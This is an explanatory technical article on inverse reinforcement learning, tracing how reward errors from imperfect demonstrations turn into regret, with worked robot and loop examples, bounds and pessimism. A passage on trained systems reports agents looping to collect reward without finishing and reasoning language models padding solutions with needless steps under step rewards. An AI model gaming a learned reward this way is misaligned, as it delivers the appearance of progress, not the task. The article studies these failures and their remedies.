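# How Errors in Rewards Learned from Imperfect Demonstrations Turn into Losses in Policy Quality

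## What is reward learning from demonstrations, and where can it go wrong?

Reward learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses demonstrations of a task to infer the demonstrator's goal, then finds its own way to achieve it. The program represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. The main approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function given the demonstrated behaviour. It is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that collects a lot of a given reward.

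Reward learning from demonstrations suits tasks that people can do but can't easily spell out, such as walking or driving. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function when the program works from camera pixels. Demonstrations can be much easier to get. For example, a car maker can learn from how its customers drive. But demonstrations are usually few or flawed, so the inferred reward is usually somewhat wrong, and the practical question is how much worse the program behaves as a result.

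### A robot and a goal

Suppose a robot can be in two places, the floor and the goal. On the floor it can walk, which takes it to the goal in one step, or wander, which leaves it on the floor. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 for each step on the floor. This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a starting state and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

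A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over time, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks at once collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 9. Another option is to drop the discount and fix the number of steps, called the horizon H. Over ten undiscounted steps, the same robot also collects 9. The two set-ups behave alike because distant rewards contribute little once they are discounted. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an endless discounted task an effective horizon on the order of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

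The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, scale it so that the shares sum to 1. (Some authors omit the scaling, so their totals are 1/(1−γ).) The return is the average reward, weighted by these shares, divided by 1−γ. The occupancy measure is useful because it describes where a policy goes separately from the reward it gets there.

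Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy that came out of the learned reward, with the true reward as the yardstick for both. Three policies for the robot look like this:

| Policy on the floor | Share walking | Share wandering | Share at the goal | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each step | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 8.18 | 0.82 |
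| Always wander | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell introduced the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for reward functions that would make it so. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's whole policy. The third uses a finite set of recorded runs, which is closer to what people have in practice. All three face a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal.

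Many different rewards can explain the robot's behavior. Suppose it always walks. This is optimal if the reward at the goal is 1, and also if it is 100. It is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good, and if there is a penalty of 1 for wandering and no reward for reaching the goal. In general, if x is the reward for walking, y for wandering and z for a step at the goal, always walking is optimal whenever 0.1x + 0.9z is at least y. Watching the robot for longer does not rule out any of these rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) stress in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards remain possible however many demonstrations the learner has.

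Some of the leftover differences are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by 100, which never changes which policy is best. Others do change it, though perhaps only in situations that the demonstrator never faced, as Gleave and Toyer note. For example, the robot might have a third action, standing still on the floor, with a reward of 0. Standing still is worse than walking if the robot is rewarded for reaching the goal, but just as good if it is only penalized for wandering.

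Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Since *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021), much of the theory has instead kept the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. For imperfect demonstrators, the set can be defined as every reward under which they fall short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. A program that has to act must still choose one reward from the set.

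### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from actions, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces the demonstrator's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three such models as standard.

The **optimal** model assumes that the demonstrator only takes best actions. This assumption is simple, but a single mistake by the demonstrator can badly distort the learned reward. Suppose the learner knows that only the goal can carry a reward, but not how large the reward is. If the demonstrator usually walks toward the goal but wanders once, its behavior can be optimal only if the goal's reward is exactly zero.

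A **Boltzmann-rational** demonstrator is more likely to take better actions. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir built an IRL method on this idea in 2007. In the robot example, Q\* is 9 for walking and 8.1 for wandering, since wandering only delays the goal by a step. The demonstrator walks 71% of the time with β = 1 and about 99% with β = 5. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the model approaches the optimal one.

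In the **maximum causal entropy** model, which Ziebart introduced, the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus, with weight α, for the randomness (entropy) of the action choice at each step. The formula is similar to the Boltzmann one, but the value of an action also includes future bonuses. With α = 1, the robot's demonstrator walks only 61% of the time, because staying on the floor keeps open the chance to randomise again. Skalse and Abate defend the model's psychology with the example of choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if every connection works. A person of limited ability may well take the direct train because that plan still works if they make mistakes, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference.

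(The names are not used uniformly. Some authors say "Boltzmann-rational" for a distribution over whole runs, which comes out as the maximum-entropy policy.)

Randomness in the demonstrator's choices helps the learner infer the size of rewards. If the demonstrator always walks, the learner can infer only that walking is at least as good as wandering. If the demonstrator walks 71% of the time, a learner that knows β can also infer how much better walking is. This is why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes fully deterministic experts from its framework. If the learner has the wrong β, the reward it learns in this example is wrong only in scale, since 71% fits a goal worth 1 with β = 1 and a goal worth 0.5 with β = 2 equally well.

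Using the wrong model altogether is called misspecification. It is to some degree unavoidable because, as Skalse and Abate put it, a full account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In a mild case from the robot example, a learner that sees 61% walking and inverts the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 will estimate the goal's value as 0.51 when it is really 1. This error causes no loss in policy quality, because a robot that maximises the learned reward still walks.

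### The chain from demonstrations to policy

The full procedure estimates the demonstrator's behaviour from demonstrations, learns a reward from that estimate, and then optimises a policy for that reward. Each step can introduce error.

The learner estimates from the recordings how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the simplest method, which is to count the actions taken in each state and give all actions equal probability in states that never appear in the data. These estimates contain estimation error, and those for unvisited states are pure guesses. The learner often has to estimate the environment too. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes an adviser who prefers a treasure to a carrot but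 recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that doesn't know how hard the paths are would conclude that the adviser likes carrots best.

Next, the learner inverts its behavioural model to get a reward. Error in this reward comes from the earlier estimation error, from misspecification, and from choosing one reward among the many that fit. Theorists measure reward error in two ways. The worst-case reward error ε is the largest gap between the learned and true reward over all states and actions. The average reward error weights each gap by how often that state and action appear in the data.

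Finally, the program searches for the policy with the highest return under the learned reward. The error can vanish at this step, as it did for the misjudged goal above, or it can grow. Optimisation favours whatever has a high learned reward, even where that reward is high by mistake, and the resulting policy may collect the mistaken reward at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that a wrong reward in a hard-to-reach state hardly affects the policy. The final loss in policy quality is the regret. A small ε bounds the regret, but the bound grows with 1/(1−γ).

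### Too few demonstrations, random slips, systematic bias

Kim and colleagues attribute imperfect demonstrations to limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data. Their examples range from robot operators of uneven ability to human raters whose judgments help train language models. For tracing errors, whether more data would help matters more than where the imperfections came from.

Errors from having too few demonstrations are easy to understand. Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the learner knows this and knows that only the goal carries a reward. The learner gets three clips, each showing only the first choice of a run. There is about a 20% chance that more clips show wandering than walking. If one shows walking and two show wandering, the learner infers a goal reward of −0.08, and a robot that maximises this reward wanders forever, with a regret of 9,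 the worst possible. With twenty clips, the chance that wandering outnumbers walking drops to 1.3%.

Random slips are deviations that are independent of one another, such as an occasional wrong turn. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are meant to account for them. Slips make the data noisier, so the learner needs more of it, but if the noise model is right, the estimate still converges to the true reward, up to the ambiguity that no number of demonstrations can remove.

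Systematic bias is a deviation that repeats. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate it with a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row even though a shorter one is available. A Boltzmann model with a fixed reward still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it models each day's choice as an independent error. A program learning the reward would instead wrongly infer that the commuter prefers the longer route. Similarly, if a persistent habit makes the robot's demonstrator walk only 40% of the time, a learner with a million clips will estimate the goal at −0.045 with high confidence, and the robot will never go there. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a separate term for this kind of error in its guarantees, and more samples from the expert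 or the environment do not reduce it.

### Why learn a reward at all?

The stubborn demonstrator still earns a return of 7.83, because it walks 40% of the time and so reaches the goal fairly soon. A program that copied those action frequencies would earn the same, but the program that inferred a reward and optimised it earns 0. Copying is safer here, so reward learning needs some justification.

One reason to learn a reward instead of copying the demonstrator is that optimising the reward can correct slips. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 earns 8.65, and so does a copy of it, while a robot that has learned roughly the right reward always walks and earns 9. The larger reason is that a reward can still apply when the environment changes. If the goal moves to another room, a copied policy will keep heading for the old one, but "be at the goal" still describes the task. Laidlaw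 and Dragan observe that copying takes a lot of data from the environment where the program will work, whereas reward-based models often need little data and tend to transfer more easily to new environments. Someone may also want the reward for its own sake, to learn what a person or an animal is trying to achieve.

How accurate the learned reward has to be depends on which of these uses it is for. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is enough for a robot that stays in the same building, but not for a robot that has to work somewhere new or a researcher who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

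## How much can a policy lose when the reward is slightly wrong everywhere?

The simplest guarantee for a policy obtained from a learned reward is that if the worst-case reward error is ε, the policy's regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 2Hε in a task with H undiscounted steps. How reassuring this is depends on the task, because the same ε can reduce the return by 2% of what is achievable in one task and by all of it in another.

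### Deriving the bound

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, J(π) for the return of a policy π under r, and Ĵ(π) for its return under r̂. Changing the reward doesn't change the environment, so a fixed policy passes through the same states and actions with the same probabilities either way. Only the rewards attached to them differ. At step t they differ by at most ε, which the discount shrinks to γᵗε. Summing over all steps gives

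|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, any policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most 1. Over H undiscounted steps, the difference is at most Hε.

The difference between the two returns is exactly the average of r̂ − r, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, divided by 1−γ. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* derive this from a more general identity that also allows for errors in the learner's model of the environment. The bound ε/(1−γ) can overstate the difference because errors of opposite sign cancel and errors in places the policy never visits have no effect. The difference reaches the full ε/(1−γ) only if the learned reward errs by ε in the same direction at every step.

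To get from returns to regret, let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned one. Adding and subtracting their returns under the learned reward splits the regret into three differences:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Each is at most ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under the learned reward. So the regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ). For a fixed horizon H, the same argument gives a bound of 2Hε. Zhang (2025) uses this standard split in *Lecture 2b* for the case where the reward is known and the environment is uncertain.

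The middle bracket relies on a perfect planner, and real planners often stop early or settle for a policy that is only locally good. If the planner's policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward by δ, the middle bracket is at most δ and the bound becomes

regret ≤ 2ε/(1−γ) + δ.

δ is not multiplied by 1/(1−γ), because it is already a difference between whole returns. *Certainty Equivalence* builds on this separation between estimation and planning, which lets one study each on its own and add the two errors at the end.

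A single factor of 1/(1−γ) is fairly good for this field. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) lists the same factor for the reward error in a 2007 algorithm by Syed and Schapire, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and has a larger loss bound when the reward doesn't fit that form. For a program that copies the demonstrator's actions, the 2019 paper's bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ).

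### Why the bound can't be improved

A process with one state and two actions shows that the bound is tight. The first action has a true reward of 2ε per step and the second has a true reward of 0. Suppose the learned reward understates the first by ε and overstates the second by ε, so that both appear to be worth ε. The planner may then always choose the second action, which loses 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1−γ) in total (2Hε over H steps). The example doesn't depend on the tie. If the first action's true reward is slightly less than 2ε and the errors are the same, the planner must choose the second, and the loss can still be arbitrarily close to the bound. Any better guarantee therefore has to use information besides ε.

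With γ = 0.9, the robot from the previous section (return 9 for walking, 0 for wandering) can also reach the bound. The worst arrangement of errors lowers the rewards for walking and for being at the goal by ε and raises the reward for wandering by ε. As long as ε is below 0.45, the robot still walks and loses nothing. At 0.45, both options seem to return 4.5, and if the robot wanders, its regret is 9, which is exactly the bound of 2 × 0.45 × 10. Regret in this task jumps from zero to the bound once the error is large enough, so the bound is a poor forecast of the typical loss.

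### A goal and a loop

The robot could tolerate an error of almost half the largest reward because it kept receiving rewards at the goal. It could tolerate a much smaller error if the goal gave a reward only once.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an agent can choose between two actions. One takes it to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other gives a reward of 0 and returns it to the same state. The best policy goes to the goal at once, for a return of 1. Now suppose the learned reward is wrong by 0.01 for each action, giving 0.99 for the goal and 0.01 for each loop. Under the learned reward, looping forever has a return of 0.01 / (1 − γ) = 1, which is slightly more than 0.99. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore loops forever, and its true return is 0.

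The program never stops looping to collect the goal. At every step, going now is worth 0.99, while looping once more and then going is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9901. Looping is better by 0.0001, and the comparison is the same at the next step.

Someone checking the learned reward by hand would find 0.99 in place of 1 and 0.01 in place of 0, and would probably accept it as accurate. The regret is also very sensitive to the size of the error. Under the learned reward, the goal seems to be worth 1 − ε and the loop ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the policy switches to the loop when ε passes 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the regret jumps from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.999, the switch comes at about 0.001.

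The bound in this example is 2, twice the actual loss, because the goal gives its reward only once and the learned reward can therefore understate it only once. If the learned reward also contained a mistaken penalty of 0.01 for every step after the task ended, the program would pass up even a goal worth almost 2, and the bound would be tight again.

One variation replaces the discount with a fixed horizon of 100 steps. A policy that can count steps will loop 99 times, collect an imaginary reward of 0.99, and then go to the goal on the last step, so it loses nothing. If the policy must stick with its first choice, the failure returns, because 100 loops appear to be worth 1.0 and the goal 0.99. The discounted version has no last step, so the policy puts off the goal forever.

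The second variation uses an imprecise planner. Going straight to the goal earns only 0.01 less than the best return under the learned reward, so a planner that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best might well choose it and earn the full 1. A less precise planner makes the bound containing δ worse, but it doesn't necessarily choose a worse policy.

### Loops in trained systems

Something close to this example happens in practice. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the program's, and the program is rewarded for steps that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. One common reward formula is always positive, while the end of a run implicitly gives a reward of zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this encourages a program to move in loops, or to take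 tiny steps near the demonstrated states, without finishing the task.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The program can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first leg before going to the goal. The step back earns almost no reward, because the demonstrator never takes it, but the program collects the reward for the first leg twice. With γ = 0.99, the detour is worse than the demonstrated route only if the reward for the first leg is less than about 2% of the reward for the final step. A fully trained classifier would give 0.3 for the first leg and 0.477 for the final step, a ratio of 63%. That error is much larger than the 0.01 in the example above, so the case is better evidence for the mechanism than for the danger of tiny errors, although the 2% threshold leaves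 little margin.

A perfect classifier can still produce a reward that favors never finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a classifier that gives a fixed reward for each demonstrated action and zero for any other. The agent can follow the demonstrator until just before the end, then alternate between a step back, which earns nothing, and a step forward, which earns the reward. If finishing earns the reward once and nothing afterwards, alternating forever earns a higher discounted return than finishing when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62.

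Another common formula for the reward is always negative, which causes the opposite problem. The program learns to end the run as early as it can, even where the demonstrator aims to keep going. Kostrikov and colleagues remedy this by also learning a reward for the state after a run ends, instead of leaving it at zero. A program can then learn from the demonstrations whether finishing is desirable.

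Language models trained to reason show similar behaviour. Their learned reward usually comes from judgments of individual reasoning steps rather than from demonstrations, but the step rewards add up in the same way. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that training models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on such rewards led to nonsensical text and unnecessary reasoning steps. Clipping the step rewards and limiting the total that a model can collect reduced the problem. The limit on the total addresses the same weakness as in the loop, where a small reward can recur any number of times. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several studies in which models padded their solutions with correct but needless steps, or wrote very few steps, without getting more answers right.

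### How much of the return is at risk

In many tasks, the bound 2ε/(1−γ) is small compared with the greatest possible return. If a reward of up to 1 is available at every step, that return is 1/(1−γ), the scale that Jiang and Xie use for returns in general. The bound is then 2ε times the greatest possible return, whatever the discount factor, so an error of 0.01 can lower the return by at most 2% of that maximum.

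More generally, dividing the bound by the best policy's return gives 2ε divided by that policy's average reward, weighted by its occupancy measure. The table lists this ratio for three tasks with ε = 0.01.

| Task | γ | Best return | Average reward of the best policy | Bound on regret | Bound as a share of the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 at every step | 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
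| Robot that walks to a goal and stays | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Goal that pays 1 once | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 200% |

The first and last tasks have the same discount factor, error and bound. Small, steady errors are dangerous in tasks like the last one, where they can add up to much more than the true return. Many practical tasks have this form, because people often care only about reaching the goal or getting the right answer.

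A loss that is a small share of the return can still be the largest loss possible. Take the process with one state and two actions again, and let the actions give rewards of 1 and 0.98 per step. If the learned reward is 0.99 for both, the program may always choose the worse action. With γ = 0.99, its return is then 98 instead of 100. This is a loss of only 2%, but no policy can do worse. Whether this matters depends on what the rewards represent. If 0.98 is just a constant added to every reward, subtracting it leaves rewards of 0.02 and 0, and the program loses the entire return.

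Singh and Yee (1994) warn in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that when the only aim is to reach a goal and the discount factor is small, a policy that never reaches it may lose very little return. For example, with γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal after ten steps is worth only about 0.001 at the start, so a policy with a regret of 0.001 may never reach the goal.

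This also limits one tempting remedy, which is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound for this case. With true discount factor γ₀, planning discount factor γ̂ no larger than γ₀, and rewards between 0 and R_max, the regret is at most

2ε/(1−γ̂) + (γ₀ − γ̂)·R_max / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)).

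When the two discount factors match, the second term vanishes and the basic bound remains. In the goal-and-loop example, planning with γ̂ = 0.9 solves the problem completely, because the loop now seems to be worth 0.1 and the goal 0.99. The formula doesn't reflect this, because its first term drops from 2 to 0.2 but its second term is 90.

The second term still describes a real loss. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away, the learned reward is correct along the way there, and the other errors are only 0.001. A program that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 values the goal at about 0.60 and the loop at 0.1, so it heads for the goal. With a factor of 0.9, it values the goal at about 0.005 and the loop at 0.01, so it stays in the loop. In experiments on four small simulated tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, however, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu found that planning with a smaller factor gave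 policies closer to the demonstrator's at every amount of data they tried. They attribute the benefit mainly to less overfitting when demonstrations are scarce.

### The looser route through value functions

Many textbooks approach the problem through value functions instead, which gives a much weaker bound for reward errors. Suppose a program estimates Q\*, the return from taking an action and then acting optimally, to within η for every state and action, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Singh and Yee prove that it loses at most 2η/(1−γ).

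Their argument starts from the state where the program has its greatest loss, L. The program estimated that the action it chose there was at least as good as the best one. Each estimate is off by at most η, so this choice loses at most 2η. From the next state onwards, the program can lose at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2η + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2η/(1−γ).

To apply this to a learned reward, we set η = ε/(1−γ), because an error of ε in the reward changes every policy's return, and therefore the best achievable returns, by at most that much. The regret is then at most 2ε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 200, while the direct bound is 2. A task with rewards between 0 and 1 can't return more than 100, so the bound of 200 guarantees nothing.

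The extra factor comes from counting the same errors repeatedly. An estimate of Q\* already includes the reward errors at all future steps. Singh and Yee's argument adds the whole error in the estimate at the program's first choice, again at its second, and so on, so a reward error 50 steps ahead is counted at every choice up to that point. The direct proof adds up each policy's reward errors only once.

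The process with one state and two actions shows why Singh and Yee's theorem gives a loose bound for reward errors. With γ = 0.99, reward errors of 0.01 can shift each estimate of Q\* by as much as 1. Nearly all of that shift comes from the future, which is the same whichever action the program takes now, so both estimates shift together. The gap between them, which determines the choice, is off by at most 0.02. The theorem doesn't account for this because it has to hold for any table of estimates, including tables that no slightly wrong reward could produce. For such tables 2η/(1−γ) is tight, so it is the right bound for a program that approximates the values directly.

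*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, calls Singh and Yee's result "Q-error amplification". The textbook uses the result to analyse a program that estimates its environment from samples, notes that this introduces "an additional horizon factor", and then removes that factor with a more careful argument.

Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can introduce a second factor of 1/(1−γ). In *Certainty Equivalence*, the bound for a program that estimates both the reward and the transition probabilities grows with 1/(1−γ)². An error in the reward affects only the reward predicted for a single step, but an error in a transition probability affects which state the program is predicted to reach, and the values of two states can differ by as much as 1/(1−γ).

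These bounds are of little use without a value for the error. Singh and Yee note that nobody can compute η directly, since that would require the optimal values, but they suggest running one more planning update on the table and measuring how much the values change. A learned reward can't be checked this way because the demonstrations never show the true reward. Any figure for ε has to come from an analysis of how the learner obtained its reward. Such an analysis can most easily establish that the average reward error is small, which is a weaker guarantee than a small ε.

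## Why does a low average error on the data not protect the policy?

Training can make a learned reward accurate on average over the states and actions in the data. But regret depends on how accurate the reward is at the states and actions the new policy visits, and the new policy visits those where the learned reward is high. So a reward with an average error of 0.001 can still produce a policy whose regret is close to the maximum possible for the task.

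### Two averages of the same error

As the previous section noted, the gap between a policy's learned and true returns depends only on the reward errors where that policy goes. To see why, group the return by state and action instead of by time. Each pair (s,a) contributes its reward times d^π(s,a)/(1−γ), where d^π is the policy's occupancy measure. Doing this for both rewards and subtracting gives

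Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from d^π.

Jiang and Xie prove a more general identity for any guess at a policy's value function. Its error term is the amount by which the guess violates the Bellman equation, which sets the value now equal to the reward now plus the discounted value at the next step. If the guess is the policy's exact value under r̂, the violation at each pair is r̂ − r, and the identity becomes the one above.

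Training controls a different average. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the data at each pair, and let ε̄ be the average of |r̂ − r| under μ. The coverage coefficient C_π is the largest value of d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a). Since d^π is at most C_π times μ everywhere, the average error along the policy's path is at most C_π·ε̄, and therefore

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ C_π·ε̄/(1−γ).

The regret argument from the previous section needs this for both the best policy π\* and the chosen policy π̂, so the regret is at most (C_π\* + C_π̂)·ε̄/(1−γ). If either policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, its coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. (Many learners minimise squared error instead. The root-mean-square error then replaces ε̄, and the square root of each coefficient replaces the coefficient.)

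Suppose a problem has one state, two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The usual action makes up 99.9% of the data, and its true reward of 0.99 is learned correctly. The rare action makes up the other 0.1%, and its true reward is 0 but its learned reward is 1. The average error on the data is then 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward takes the rare action at every step, so its true discounted return is 0 instead of 99. As the true reward of the usual action approaches 1, the loss approaches 100.

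The coverage coefficient of the new policy is 1/0.001 = 1000. Multiplying it by the average error, 0.001, and by 1/(1−γ) = 100 gives 100, which is exactly the amount by which the learned reward overstates this policy's return. Mistakenly using the average error as ε in the worst-case bound 2ε/(1−γ) would give a regret of at most 0.2.

A held-out test set doesn't help much, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no rare action at all, and then the measured error is zero.

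Demonstrations are a narrow kind of data. They follow the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so the coverage coefficient of the demonstrator's policy is 1, while that of a policy that behaves differently can be very large. The method in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of recorded runs to find rewards under which the expert is close to optimal compared with policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the expert does. The main part of the allowed error grows with B/√N, where N is the number of runs. To include every policy, B may have to be as large as one over the share of the expert's rarest state-action pair. If that share is 0.1%, B is 1000, and keeping this part of the error as small as it would be at B = 1 takes a million times as many runs.

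### Why the best-looking policy is often an overrated one

Errors of opposite sign tend to cancel for a policy fixed in advance, but the program picks its policy after the errors have occurred, and partly because of them.

Suppose one action has a reward of 1, which the learner knows exactly, and 100 other actions have a true reward of 0, which the learner measures with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of these 100 actions has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than the good one, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does, and then the learner chooses an action with a reward of 0. With 10 badly measured actions, that chance is 21%. The measurements are equally accurate in both cases, and the second is safer only because the learner has fewer actions to choose from.

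The direction of an error also matters. Underrating a bad action does no harm, since the program wasn't going to choose it anyway. Overrating it does harm only if the action ends up rated above the best one, in which case the program may choose it at every step. An average of absolute or squared errors counts both directions the same.

### Comparisons that leave one thing almost unmeasured

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this formally. Its data are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options, as in the training of language models. The result also matters for demonstrations, because the maximum-entropy model treats a demonstration as a choice of one run among many, and the paper covers both kinds of data with the same techniques.

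Most of the paper concerns contextual bandits, which are decision problems where a state (say, a prompt) arrives, the program takes one action (a response), and the task ends. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. The person follows the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring option 1 to option 0 is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)). This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and two options. The learner picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable (maximum likelihood).

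The good news is that these weights converge. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The paper measures this error in a data-weighted norm, which works out to the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that people actually compared. So it is an average error on the data. (The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards that the model allows. When one option is far better than the other, people nearly always give the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the gap.)

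A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward, can lose at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. The paper's example has a single state and four actions, here called A to D. The learner doesn't know the weights of the two features, whose true values are −1 and 0.1.

| Option | Features | True reward | Learned reward after one unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
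| B | 1, 0 | −1 | about 1.4 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons. These two options differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates that feature's weight well. The remaining comparison is between B and C, which differ only in the first feature. C's reward is higher by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model a person still prefers B with probability 0.27.

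If that happens, the only evidence about the first feature suggests that it is good. Maximum likelihood then makes its weight as large as the limits on the weights allow, which is about 1.4. A now looks best, and choosing it costs 1 compared with D. The average loss is therefore around 0.27. The proof settles for a more conservative 0.13, which is still above 0.1. (The theorem covers every n above 1, although one step of the written proof assumes n above 500.)

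With n = 1000, the wrong weight is off by about 2.4, but it affects only one comparison in a thousand, so it adds about 0.075 to the root-mean-square error on the data.

The theorem's construction keeps the number of comparisons between B and C at one as n grows, so the data get more lopsided. If these comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, however small, the learner would eventually rank B and C correctly, and maximum likelihood would converge to the best policy. The theorem therefore rules out only guarantees that depend solely on the size of the data set.

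*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simpler version with three options and no features. The first option has a reward of 1 and the other two have rewards of 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The third option wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the first option's, because no other comparison includes the third option. The greedy policy then chooses the third option and loses 1 in reward.

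The average error is small, rather than infinite, if the learner limits the gap between any two rewards to 2. The learned gap between the first and third options is then −2 when it should be 1. This error of 3 in one comparison out of 1,001 adds only 0.003 to the average, but the policy still loses 1. The problem gets worse with more options. If ten bad options are each compared once with the good one, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

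### Pessimism

Pessimism lowers an option's estimated reward more when less data supports it. In the 2023 version by Zhu and colleagues, the learner forms a confidence set of all weights within the error bound of the maximum-likelihood estimate. It then scores each policy by its lowest return under any weights in the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

The regret argument shows why this helps. Write J̲(π) for the pessimistic score, and split the regret into three differences as before:

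J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J̲(π\*)] + [J̲(π\*) − J̲(π̂)] + [J̲(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest score. The last bracket used to measure how much the learner overrated its chosen policy. Now it can't be positive either if the true weights are in the confidence set, because the lowest return over that set is at most the true return. The bound therefore depends only on the first bracket, which is the uncertainty about the best policy, and no longer on what the data show about all the other policies.

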